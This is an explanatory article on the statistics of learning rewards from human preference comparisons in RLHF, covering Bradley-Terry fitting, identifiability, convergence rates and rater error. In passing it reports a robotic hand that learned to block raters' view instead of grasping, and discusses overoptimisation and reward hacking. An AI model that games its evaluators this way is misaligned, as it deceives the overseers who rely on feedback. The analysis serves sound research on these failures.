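# Does learning from human preferences recover the true reward? Consistency, convergence and rater error in RLHF

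## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People compare pairs of the system's outputs, a program fits a numerical score to their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs score well. Engineers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and sometimes on robot control. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, and credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the present method. The method is practical because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is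 better than to write a good one.

The fitted score is a stand-in for what people want. Collecting more comparisons does not always bring the score closer to what people want, and training a system on a closer score does not always make the system behave better. We need some definitions to say when these improvements occur.

### Three steps and one small example

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response, and training changes those probabilities. The starting policy is usually a language model that engineers have already tuned on written examples of good answers.

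The first step is to collect comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take one from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Suppose now that a hundred raters make the same comparison and 88 of them choose Ramaphosa. (The hundred raters are hypothetical, and so are the figures worked out from them below.)

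The second step is to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a number. The usual assumption about how raters choose is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Two answers with equal rewards split the raters evenly. A gap of 2 gives the better answer 88% of the votes and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Fitting means finding the maximum likelihood estimate, the reward under which the observed choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising the average log-likelihood loss over n comparisons:

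loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

For the hundred votes, this loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.37 at a gap of 2 and 0.50 at a gap of 4, where the model assigns too little probability to the twelve dissenting votes. The loss is lowest at a gap of ln(88/12), or about 1.99. The dissenting votes are therefore informative, because they determine the size of the estimated gap. If all hundred raters had agreed, the loss would have kept falling as the gap grew, and no finite estimate would have been best.

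A real reward model has to score answers that nobody compared. Engineers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. Liu and colleagues note that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, fitting it reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two answers being compared.

The third step optimises the policy. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

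average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

where y is a response and the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The coefficient β sets the charge for moving, so a larger β means weaker optimisation. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of their method:

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

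Suppose the starting policy answers "Zuma" 60% of the time and "Ramaphosa" 40%. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 1, the optimal policy answers "Ramaphosa" 83% of the time. The share rises to 97% at β = 0.5 and falls to 52% at β = 4. Training approximates this optimum, commonly with proximal policy optimisation, which samples answers, scores them and shifts the probabilities a little at a time. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to what raters saw, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring response.

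Solving the formula for the reward shows that β · log(π(y)/π_start(y)) equals the reward plus a constant. In the example with β = 1, this quantity is 0.73 for "Ramaphosa" and −1.26 for "Zuma", which gives the same gap of 1.99. Direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, fits this expression to the comparisons with the same log-likelihood loss, so it needs no separate reward model. It still estimates a reward implicitly, so errors in the raters' comparisons, or in inferring a reward from them, can affect it too.

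### What "true reward" can mean

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model assumes that a true reward exists. The formal framework in Casper and colleagues also starts with a person whose desires match some reward function, though they warn that this framework fails to reflect reality in several ways. In practice, researchers use "true reward" to mean at least four different things.

The narrowest sense of "true reward" is one rater's present judgement, meaning the score that would reproduce what this person tends to choose today, given what they know. If a rater who last followed South African politics in 2016 picks "Jacob Zuma" as the current president, the label accurately reports that rater's present judgement, even though the answer is out of date.

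A developer who trains one chatbot for everybody usually wants some average over a population, in which case the same vote counts as one of 12 against 88. The developer still has to choose which average. Liu and colleagues list an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personal utility and a robust aggregate as candidates, and they regard choosing the target as the central statistical problem, ahead of fitting a richer model. Rawat (2026) argues in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that pooling labels from many evaluators produces a score that depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss, not a neutral human preference. For example, the 88 votes could come from a hundred people who each choose Ramaphosa 88% of the time, or from 88 people who would always choose him and 12 who never would. With one label per person, the two populations produce the same data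 and the same fitted gap of 2, although that gap describes individual preferences only in the first population.

People who worry about whether RLHF works often have a third target in mind, informed judgement, which is what raters would decide if they knew the facts, saw everything relevant and had time to think. By this standard the "Zuma" vote is a mistake. Casper and colleagues describe the problem as a difference between approval and desirability. Developers train the reward model on approval, so a policy can score well by doing what people approve of even when it isn't good. Informed judgement is the hardest of these targets to measure because ordinary raters do not supply it, and researchers mostly measure it on tasks that have an answer key.

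In a simulation, the true reward is a score that the experimenter wrote into the program. Rawat gives a toy example of choosing whether to keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, keeping it has a reward of 1.0 and replacing it has a reward of −0.5, the starting policy keeps it 60% of the time, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy keeps it 96.8% of the time, and applying the formula in reverse to that policy gives rewards of 0.24 and −1.26. Both are too low by 0.76, but the difference between them, 1.5, is correct. We can't check recovered rewards this way for human raters, because we have no record of their true rewards.

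The same data can therefore make an estimate look right or wrong, depending on whether it is compared with the raters' opinion or with the facts. If 88 of the hundred raters had chosen "Zuma", more votes from people like them would have brought the estimate closer to present opinion, but it would still be just as wrong about who is president.

### Four questions inside one

"Recovering the reward" bundles together questions that need separate answers:

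- Is the reward identifiable? That is, would unlimited comparisons single out one reward, or leave a set of rewards that fit equally well? The engine case already shows one limit, since the level of the rewards stayed undetermined.
- Does the estimate converge on the true reward as comparisons accumulate, and how fast does the error shrink?
- If raters do not choose in the way the fitted model assumes (a mismatch called misspecification), what does the estimate approach instead?
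- Does the trained policy do well by the true reward? The usual measure is regret, the true reward lost by using this policy and not the best one.

When the rater model is wrong, the estimate approaches the reward whose predicted choices best fit the real ones, as measured by the same log-likelihood loss. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of all raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce these circular preferences. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the fit settles on equal rewards for all three answers and predicts an even split where the raters divided two to one. Collecting more comparisons reduces the random variation in the estimate but does not correct this error.

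The question about the policy is separate because optimisation favours whichever responses score highest, including those that raters never compared. Suppose the starting policy gives a third answer 1% of the time, a long and confident falsehood about a Zuma re-election. With no comparisons involving this answer, the reward model wrongly scores it at 6, while "Zuma" has 0 and "Ramaphosa" has 2. The optimal policy then gives the falsehood 53% of the time at β = 1 and about 3% of the time at β = 4. The reward model was nearly perfect on every pair that raters saw, but the comparisons lacked coverage, the degree to which the compared responses represent those that the trained policy will produce. Training so hard that the fitted score rises while the true reward falls is called overoptimisation.

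### Consistency and error

In statistics, an estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow without limit. The question of convergence above uses this sense, which is easy to confuse with two everyday ones. A rater is consistent if they give the same answer when shown the same pair again. A reward model is consistent if it gives similar scores to equivalent inputs and different scores to inputs that differ in substance. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward Inconsistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models can tell apart inputs that differ in substance, using pairs of similarly worded instructions that call for different answers. A good reward model should rank each instruction with its own answer above the mismatched combinations, and models trained with the standard ranking objective did far worse at this than average humans.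 None of the three kinds of consistency guarantees the others. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly repeatable, but an estimator trained on that rater's choices will converge on a reward for length.

Some rater errors depend on the content of the responses, and others are random. A random error is a wrong label that is equally likely for any pair of responses, as when a rater means to choose the Ramaphosa answer but hits the wrong button. The Bradley-Terry model already includes some chance, but under that model raters pick the worse answer often when the gap in reward is small and hardly ever when it is large. A slip of the finger is just as likely when the gap is large, so even purely random errors make the model slightly wrong.

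A systematic error recurs in the same direction for a recognisable kind of response. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object. Raters judged it from two-dimensional images, in which a hand reaching the object looked the same as a hand placed between the object and the viewer, and the hand learned to block the view. Adding more raters would not have corrected the error, because they would have judged from the same images.

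The same cause can lead a rater to make random or systematic errors. Casper and colleagues list inattention, time pressure and pay per example among the sources of simple mistakes, and note that mistakes can be correlated across annotators. A tired rater might make random errors by clicking anywhere, or systematic ones by skimming and rewarding whatever looks thorough. There is some dispute over how far random errors cancel out in large samples and how much damage systematic errors do.

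### Human preferences in training in 2026

Developers disclose little about how much human comparison data they still use. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most model providers depend heavily on RLHF but share little about the process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statistical survey of the same title) reports that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Cost is one reason to look for substitutes. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, and many new teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead.

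In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons. The fitted reward then approximates that model's judgements or the developer's written principles, and is only indirectly linked to any human population. Automatically checkable rewards use no comparisons, because a program runs the code or checks the sum. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system whose developers chose such rewards over RLHF because every training prompt allowed an unambiguous check. They therefore didn't need a reward model, whose noise could have dominated training.

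Many recipes combine these sources. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that trains early on mathematics and code with checkable rewards and ends with RLHF to shape open-ended answers that no program can verify. Its developers put RLHF last because they consider the preference reward the easiest to game. The RLHF stage raised the score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark that reports win rates, from 38.6 to 53.0. The recipe used no new human annotation, so any human preferences in it came second-hand.

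Paid human judgement has spread beyond pairwise choices. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) reports for CNN on Mercor, a company through which tens of thousands of experts help train AI models. One of them, an emergency physician, grades medical answers against a rubric that experts in her field helped write. Developers also usually repeat the three steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the preference data and reward models in production, so the responses that raters compare change along with the policy that produces them.

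## What unlimited preference data would reveal about the reward

If every rater chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a developer with unlimited comparisons could learn the exact share of votes for each answer in each comparison. Some features of the reward would still be missing from the data. Whether that matters depends on how the developer uses the reward.

### Level and scale

Preference data cannot determine the level of the reward, because the votes depend only on the gap between two scores. Scores of 102 and 100 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 0. This ambiguity does not change a chatbot's optimal policy. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every exp(r/β) in the policy's formula by the same factor, which cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

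Unlimited preference data would reveal the scale of the reward, because the share of dissenting votes depends on the size of the reward gap between two answers. If raters never erred, all of them would choose "Ramaphosa" whether the gap was 0.1 or 10, and the data would give only a ranking. Noisy raters therefore provide more information about the reward than perfect ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, but they warn that the result relies heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

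Recovering the reward gap between two responses also requires knowing how noisy the raters are. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) models the probability of a choice as σ(α · gap), where α is the reliability of the expert choosing and can differ between experts. The choices determine the gap if α is known, but only the product α · gap if it isn't. A gap of 2 with α = 1 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 1 with α = 2. Mistaking one for the other changes the trained policy just as halving or doubling the KL penalty weight β would.

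A ranking of outcomes can also be too little to act on when an action has uncertain results. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe an agent choosing between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. The gamble gains 0.5 on average if the win is worth 11, so the agent should take it, but loses 0.5 on average if the win is worth 9. In both cases, a rater who never errs prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, so comparing outcomes would never tell the agent whether to gamble. Bradley-Terry raters would reveal the answer, but only through very rare mistakes. They would choose the safe option over the win about 12 times in 100,000 if the win is worth 9 and about twice if it is worth 11, so only an enormous dataset would show the difference.

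### Rewards spread over several steps

At each step, a robot or software agent takes an action and moves from one state to another, and the reward function gives that step a number. The return of a run is the sum of its step rewards, often with a discount factor γ that shrinks each later reward. Raters may compare complete runs or shorter segments, and the developer has to work out a reward for each step from their choices.

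Take a coding agent that repairs a bug in two steps. It first writes a test or skips it, and then makes a careful fix or a quick one. Here are two possible reward functions, without discounting:

| Step | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Write a test | 1 | −2 |
| Skip the test | 0 | 0 |
| Careful fix after a test | 2 | 5 |
| Quick fix after a test | 0 | 3 |
| Careful fix without a test | 2 | 2 |
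| Quick fix without a test | 0 | 0 |

Under both reward functions, a test with a careful fix totals 3, a careful fix alone 2, a test with a quick fix 1, and a quick fix alone 0. If raters judge complete runs by their totals, both functions predict that they will prefer a careful fix with a test to one without 73% of the time. The predictions also match for every other pair of complete runs, so unlimited data could not show whether raters value the test for itself or dislike it but accept it for what follows.

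The alternative reward moves three points from the first step to the second whenever the agent writes a test. Potential shaping generalises this change. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, with Φ = 0 where runs end, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step. In the example, Φ is −3 once a test exists and 0 otherwise. Over a complete run, the intermediate terms cancel and the return changes by −Φ(starting state). If Φ is the same for every starting state, all returns shift by the same constant, which does not affect comparisons.

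Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete runs leave nothing else about the reward undetermined, apart from the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach. The vote shares against one reference run give the return of every other run relative to it, so the data fix all returns up to one constant. Any two reward functions that fit the data therefore have returns that differ by the same constant on every run. If two runs reach a state by the same route, the rewards up to that state differ between the two functions by the same total for both runs. The rewards after that state must then also differ by the same total, however each run continues. That total depends only on the state, and it serves as Φ.

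They apply the same analysis to many kinds of data, asking for each kind which changes to the reward would leave unlimited data unchanged, and whether any of those changes would alter the result the developer wants. The table gives their results for a developer who wants an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. "Noisy" means Bradley-Terry choices with a known level of noise.

| Unlimited data | What stays open about the reward | Enough for an optimal policy? |
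|---|---|---|
| Numerical returns of complete runs | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start; unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal Φ at every start; unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | Impossible steps and the scale; in some environments, everything but the order of the step rewards and which are zero | Not always |
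| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete runs | Shaping with equal Φ at every start, the scale, unreachable steps | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational expert | Any shaping; how reward is divided among the possible results of one action | Yes |

The last column is mostly reassuring because finding an optimal policy requires little information about the reward. A change to the reward is harmless if the same actions remain best in every state, as they always do under shaping. An unknown scale is also harmless unless training includes a KL penalty, because the scale then affects how far the policy moves. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with several objectives, first identifying which rewards produce the same comparisons and then which guarantees still hold despite that ambiguity.

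Comparing segments would distinguish the true reward from the alternative in the coding example. If raters saw only the first step, then under the true reward 73% would prefer writing the test, compared with 12% under the alternative. The proof for segments also requires raters to compare a single step with an empty segment, in which nothing happens. This comparison fixes the zero point of the reward, but it is hard to imagine asking a person to make it. The proof also assumes that a rater who sees someone write a test judges that step alone, without thinking of the fix it might lead to.

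### Reusing the reward in a changed environment

Under both rewards in the coding example, the agent does best by writing a test and then fixing the bug carefully. If the agent is moved to an unreliable server, where half of all sessions break off after the first step and bring no further reward, the two rewards lead to different choices. Under the true reward, writing a test is worth 1 + ½ · 2 = 2 and skipping it is worth ½ · 2 = 1, so the agent should still write it. Under the alternative, writing the test is worth −2 + ½ · 5 = 0.5 and skipping it is worth 1. An agent trained on the alternative would therefore stop writing tests, even though that reward fitted the original comparisons perfectly. A discount factor of 0.5 would produce the same values and therefore the same mistake.

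Potential shaping is safer because it preserves the optimal policies whatever the probabilities of moving between states. Skalse and colleagues credit this result to Ng and colleagues in 1999. It fails on the unreliable server because sessions stop in a state where Φ isn't zero, before the second step has cancelled the three points. A new environment can also let the agent take steps that were unreachable in the old one. The comparisons contain no information about those steps, so the rewards learned for them depend on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

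Demonstrations carry a greater risk, because an expert's choice of action depends on the average reward the action brings and not on how that reward is divided among its possible results. If an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 10 for failure. In a new environment where the action succeeds 90% of the time, the first reward averages 9 and the second averages 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give an action any average value. The theorem applies when the reward may depend on the state an action leads to. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of runs by their returns, because the rater sees which result occurred.

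*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that standard ways of learning from demonstrations cannot guarantee a reward that works under every discount factor or every set of transition probabilities. Assuming the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities while fitting the reward can also lead to the wrong optimal policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the underlying limit to work in economics by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite environments to much more general ones. More data of the same kind would not help, but data from a second environment can. In the coding example, comparisons that included broken-off sessions would show whether raters valued the test for itself.

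### Raters who judge decisions instead of sums

So far we have assumed that raters add up the rewards within whatever they are shown. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return and question whether people choose that way. They also set a less demanding standard than recovering the reward. They call a preference model identifiable if, when it labels every pair of segments of a given length infinitely often, any reward and discount factor that together minimise the loss have the same optimal policies as the true ones. This must hold for every true reward, discount factor and segment length.

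The partial return model fails this test, even with noisy choices. Consider a task where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step raises all segments of equal length by the same amount, so no comparison changes. But each step now gives a reward of 1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Adding a constant was harmless for a chatbot, but it reverses this task because the agent can choose how long a run lasts. This is consistent with the positive result for segments in Skalse and colleagues, who allow comparisons between segments of different lengths. Knox and colleagues compare only segments of equal length, and in their grid tasks the partial return method performed catastrophically until they added a workaround. They suspect that this problem is one reason researchers often force every run to have the same length.

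Their alternative is a rater who judges regret, here meaning how much return the actions in a segment gave up compared with the best available actions:

regret(segment) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the best return obtainable from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the best return obtainable after taking action a there. Under the regret model, the probability of preferring segment A to segment B is σ(regret(B) − regret(A)). In the original goal task, two steps straight towards the goal and two steps straight away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. But each step away has a reward of −1 and adds another step to the journey back, so the segment that moves away has a regret of 4, while the one that moves towards the goal has a regret of 0. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the segment that moves towards the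 goal.

Under the regret model, unlimited preference data identify the optimal policies. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the segments that raters rank highest show which actions are optimal in every state. Those actions determine the optimal policies. This holds even if raters never err, but it assumes that they can recognise optimal behaviour and therefore already know much of what the agent is supposed to learn.

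Judging by regret also makes the reward harder to reuse. Regret depends only on Q\* and V\*, so it falls under Skalse and colleagues' theorem about changed transition probabilities, which covers any data that can be computed from Q\*. Perfect regret-based comparisons would therefore reveal the optimal policy in the original environment but could leave the reward almost unconstrained in an altered one. A rater who judged by partial return would reveal more about the reward of each outcome.

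To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge a delivery van moving around a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for most other moves. The experimenters wrote this payoff scheme, which serves as the true reward, and taught it to the subjects as dollar amounts. Each subject practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects remained.

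The regret model predicted held-out choices with an average log-likelihood loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the observed answer a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model has a real but modest advantage. (Subjects could also answer "same", and either model's loss on those answers is at least 0.69.) Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which is more telling than the difference in loss. Both models led to near-optimal policies when trained on about 180 preferences or more, but with roughly 20 to 90 the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected extra comparisons specifically to improve the partial return model, which produced policies worse than random movement without them.

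Every move in the delivery task had only one possible result. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that in such a task, judging the quality of decisions is equivalent to judging the expected outcome. The data show that people care where a segment leaves the agent, but they don't show whether people would prefer a wise decision with an unlucky result to a foolish one that turned out well by luck.

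### Wrong beliefs and other ways of asking

A rater who sees the whole segment can still be wrong about how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, make this their main objection to the regret model. In their example, a robot must reach a treasure on a grid, and the rater believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. The rater prefers a step to the left, so a learner that uses the real layout, where that step leads to a dead end, and assumes the rater knows this layout will infer a large reward on the left.

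The proposed bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the rater's own estimate of what will follow from the final state. The learner fits both the reward and this estimate, so the mistaken belief about the grid affects the estimate and not the reward. A theorem shows that the fitted reward then ranks long-run outcomes as the rater does. The theorem assumes that raters compare segments by the futures they imagine, and that in those futures early events do not permanently change how often each state occurs. A rater who expects lasting success after one choice and lasting failure after another would violate the second assumption. The method also works if raters use partial return, since the estimate of the future can be zero everywhere. But fitting partial return to choices based on bootstrapped return does not, in general, recover a reward that matches the rater's goals.

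Later work has mostly accepted that people judge a segment by more than the sum of its rewards. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between partial return and regret, because people watching a segment can extrapolate to what comes next. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete runs in its experiments, because labelling short segments by their summed rewards does not match human judgement. Comparing complete runs makes it harder for the learner to work out which steps deserve the credit, as in the coding example.

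Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make raters' choices fit a chosen preference model. Showing people the partial return or regret of each segment brought their choices close to the corresponding model, and so did training them to judge by one or the other. Showing these values requires knowing the true reward in advance, so it serves only as a proof of concept. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some combinations of model and setting. These interventions matter less for present chatbot training, which mostly treats a whole reply as one step and so removes the difference between the models. They could matter more for agents that work over many steps. But when trained subjects were asked to apply what they had learned in a new task, their choices no longer conformed to one of the two models, possibly because the subjects were tired.

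## How quickly the learned reward converges, and whether the policy follows

Developers have a limited number of comparisons, so they need to know how close the fitted reward is likely to be to the true reward after ten thousand comparisons or a million. There is a clear answer for the simplest kind of reward model, but it covers only the error on pairs that raters compared. The trained policy depends on the reward given to the answers the optimiser finds, which may differ from those pairs.

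### The error bound for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of features. A list of d numbers describes each response to a prompt, and fitting has to find the d weights. In a language model, the features usually come from a pretrained network with its last layer removed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate satisfies

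error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and C does not depend on n, d or δ. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and true reward gaps over the compared pairs, so it measures the typical error in a predicted gap for pairs like those in the data.

With 100 features and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.10 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.05 for 40,000. Halving the error bound takes four times the data, and gaining one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times the data. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% (δ = 0.001) increases the bound by only 2%.

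The proof shows that the error in the estimated weights is at most roughly the slope of the log-likelihood loss at the true weights divided by the loss's curvature near them. To get the slope, take the vote minus its predicted probability for each comparison, multiply by the difference in features, and average over the n comparisons. These terms have a mean of zero, so the slope is random noise that shrinks like √(d/n). The more sharply the loss curves upwards, the less a small slope can move the minimum away from the true weights.

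Each pair adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who would choose the first answer. This product is 0.25 for an even split, 0.105 for a reward gap of 2 and 0.018 for a gap of 4, because a nearly unanimous vote gives little information about the exact size of the gap. The proof uses the smallest value that its assumptions allow, which is included in the constant C in the short formula. A bound that allows for gaps of 4 is about six times as loose as one for gaps of 2, and it loosens exponentially as the allowed gap increases further.

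The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The true reward must be an exact weighted sum of known, fixed features, with bounded features and weights, and raters must choose independently according to the Bradley-Terry model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could also train the features while fitting the reward, a case the theorem does not cover.

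The same rate holds when raters compare complete runs by their total reward, and when they rank several answers at once. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers became six comparisons. That method also converges, but fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives a more accurate estimate when the sample is large.

### Differences that raters seldom see

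The weighted error can be small even when the learned reward has a large error about something rare. Suppose one feature records whether an answer invents a fact, and the two answers differ on it in a fraction f of comparisons. If no other feature changes along with it, a mistake in its weight adds only √f times its size to the weighted error. The mistake can therefore be 1/√f times as large as the bound on the weighted error, or 100 times as large if the answers differ on this feature in 1 of 10,000 comparisons.

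Counting votes gives the same result. Only 100 of a million comparisons would involve a difference in invention, so the weight on invention would be about as uncertain as if the developer had collected only 100 comparisons. When raters are almost evenly split, its standard error is about 0.2, against 0.002 for a feature that differs in every pair. Both errors still go to zero as the dataset grows, provided the rare difference keeps its share of the data. If that difference never appears, the bound doesn't limit the error in its weight.

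A policy that always gives the answer with the highest fitted reward loses true reward only if the reward model misestimates the gap in reward between that answer and the truly best one, and the loss cannot exceed the error in that gap. The policy can therefore do well even when the model is wrong about almost everything else. But an otherwise accurate model can still get this gap wrong, and the policy can then do badly, because raters may not have compared a similar pair of answers.

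### A policy that stays wrong at every sample size

Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen. In a problem with only four answers, a policy that maximises the estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. Their example uses only numbers, and the labels below are added for illustration.

| Answer | Invents a fact | Polite | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
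| Polite invention | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| Plain invention | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| Plain honest answer | No | No | 0 |
| Polite honest answer | No | Yes | 0.1 |

Suppose inventing a fact lowers the true reward by 1 and politeness raises it by 0.1. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a polite invention and a plain one, so the estimated value of politeness becomes more precise as n grows. The other compares the plain invention with a plain honest answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rater picks the invention 27% of the time (σ(−1) = 0.27). When that happens, the fitted weight on inventing is positive, and the policy chooses the polite invention over the polite honest answer, which loses 1.0 of true reward.

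The expected loss therefore approaches 0.27 as n grows. The proof uses a more conservative count, which gives 0.13 before rounding down. The theorem is stated for every n above 1, but the printed proof covers only n above 500. The error bound still holds throughout, but it weights the one informative comparison by 1/n, so the weighted error goes to zero even though the policy still makes up facts.

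This example is a deliberate worst case, because only one comparison is informative however large the dataset grows. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons had set the plain invention against the plain honest answer, most of those hundred votes would have favoured the invention in only about one in a million datasets. The theorem means that the total number of comparisons is a poor guide to whether maximising a fitted reward will fail, not that it usually fails. A large dataset contains plenty of relevant votes on common qualities such as politeness or length. A behaviour that rarely appears in the data, but that training might make common, is much closer to the example.

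### Discounting answers that the comparisons cover poorly

The proposed remedy is pessimism. The learner keeps every set of weights that lies within the error bound of its estimate, scores each policy by the worst of them, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. For a linear reward this amounts to

cautious score = estimated reward − (error bound) × (lack of coverage)

Comparisons measure only differences in reward, so each answer must be scored relative to a reference, here the plain honest answer. The polite honest answer differs from the reference only in politeness, which raters judged n − 1 times, so its deduction is small. Both invented answers differ from it in a feature that raters judged only once, so their deduction is large even if that judgment favored them. With enough comparisons, the policy settles on the polite honest answer, and the bound on its regret shrinks like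 1/√n.

In general, regret is at most the error bound multiplied by a factor that grows as the comparisons cover the best policy's answers less well. The data need not cover bad answers well, because the deduction steers the policy away from them. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the same guarantee holds relative to any policy they cover well. A matching lower bound shows that no method can beat the √(d/n) rate on every problem with a given level of coverage.

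The choice of reference matters a great deal. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend the features that occur most often in the data. In their own counterexample, these are the features of the plain invention, which takes part in every comparison. Relative to that reference, politeness is still a safe improvement, but honesty is a poorly covered departure. With margins as wide as the theorem needs, the cautious policy would choose the polite invention even if the single vote had favoured honesty. It would then do worse than the incautious policy, which goes wrong only 27% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the coverage factor is enormous when the reference is an invention. However, pessimism can only keep a policy close to well-documented behaviour, which may itself be bad.

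Pessimism also doesn't help when there are many comparisons but the raters are consistently wrong. If raters reliably prefer invented facts, more comparisons narrow the range of plausible weights around the wrong value, and the deduction for uncertainty shrinks toward zero.

For neural networks, the learner usually can't compute the cautious score directly. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a practical substitute because it keeps the policy close to text that the data cover. It is a crude substitute because it depends on how far the policy moves, not on how uncertain the reward estimate is there.

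A reward model with a low average error can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the model is exactly right about ordinary answers, which all have a reward of 0. The starting policy gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times, and this answer has a true reward of −2 but a fitted reward of 6. The average error over the starting policy's answers is only 0.0008. But the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward gives the bad answer 4% of the time at β = 1 and 94% of the time at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, its average true reward is almost 1.9 lower than the starting policy's.

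In such a case, the overrated answer becomes more common than all others combined once its fitted advantage exceeds β · ln(1/starting share), which is 9.2 at β = 1 and 4.6 at β = 0.5. A test set drawn from the starting policy would include the bad answer in about one pair in 5,000, so the reward model could still score almost perfectly. Experimenters with simulated raters have measured this kind of overoptimisation directly. Collecting new comparisons from the partly trained policy would reveal the problem, because the bad answer is no longer rare by then.

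### Neural-network reward models

Reward models in practice are neural networks rather than weighted sums of fixed features. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) ask why fitting such a network to comparisons should work at all. They contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes. Its 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, so each model's score is easy to estimate separately. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N · log N.

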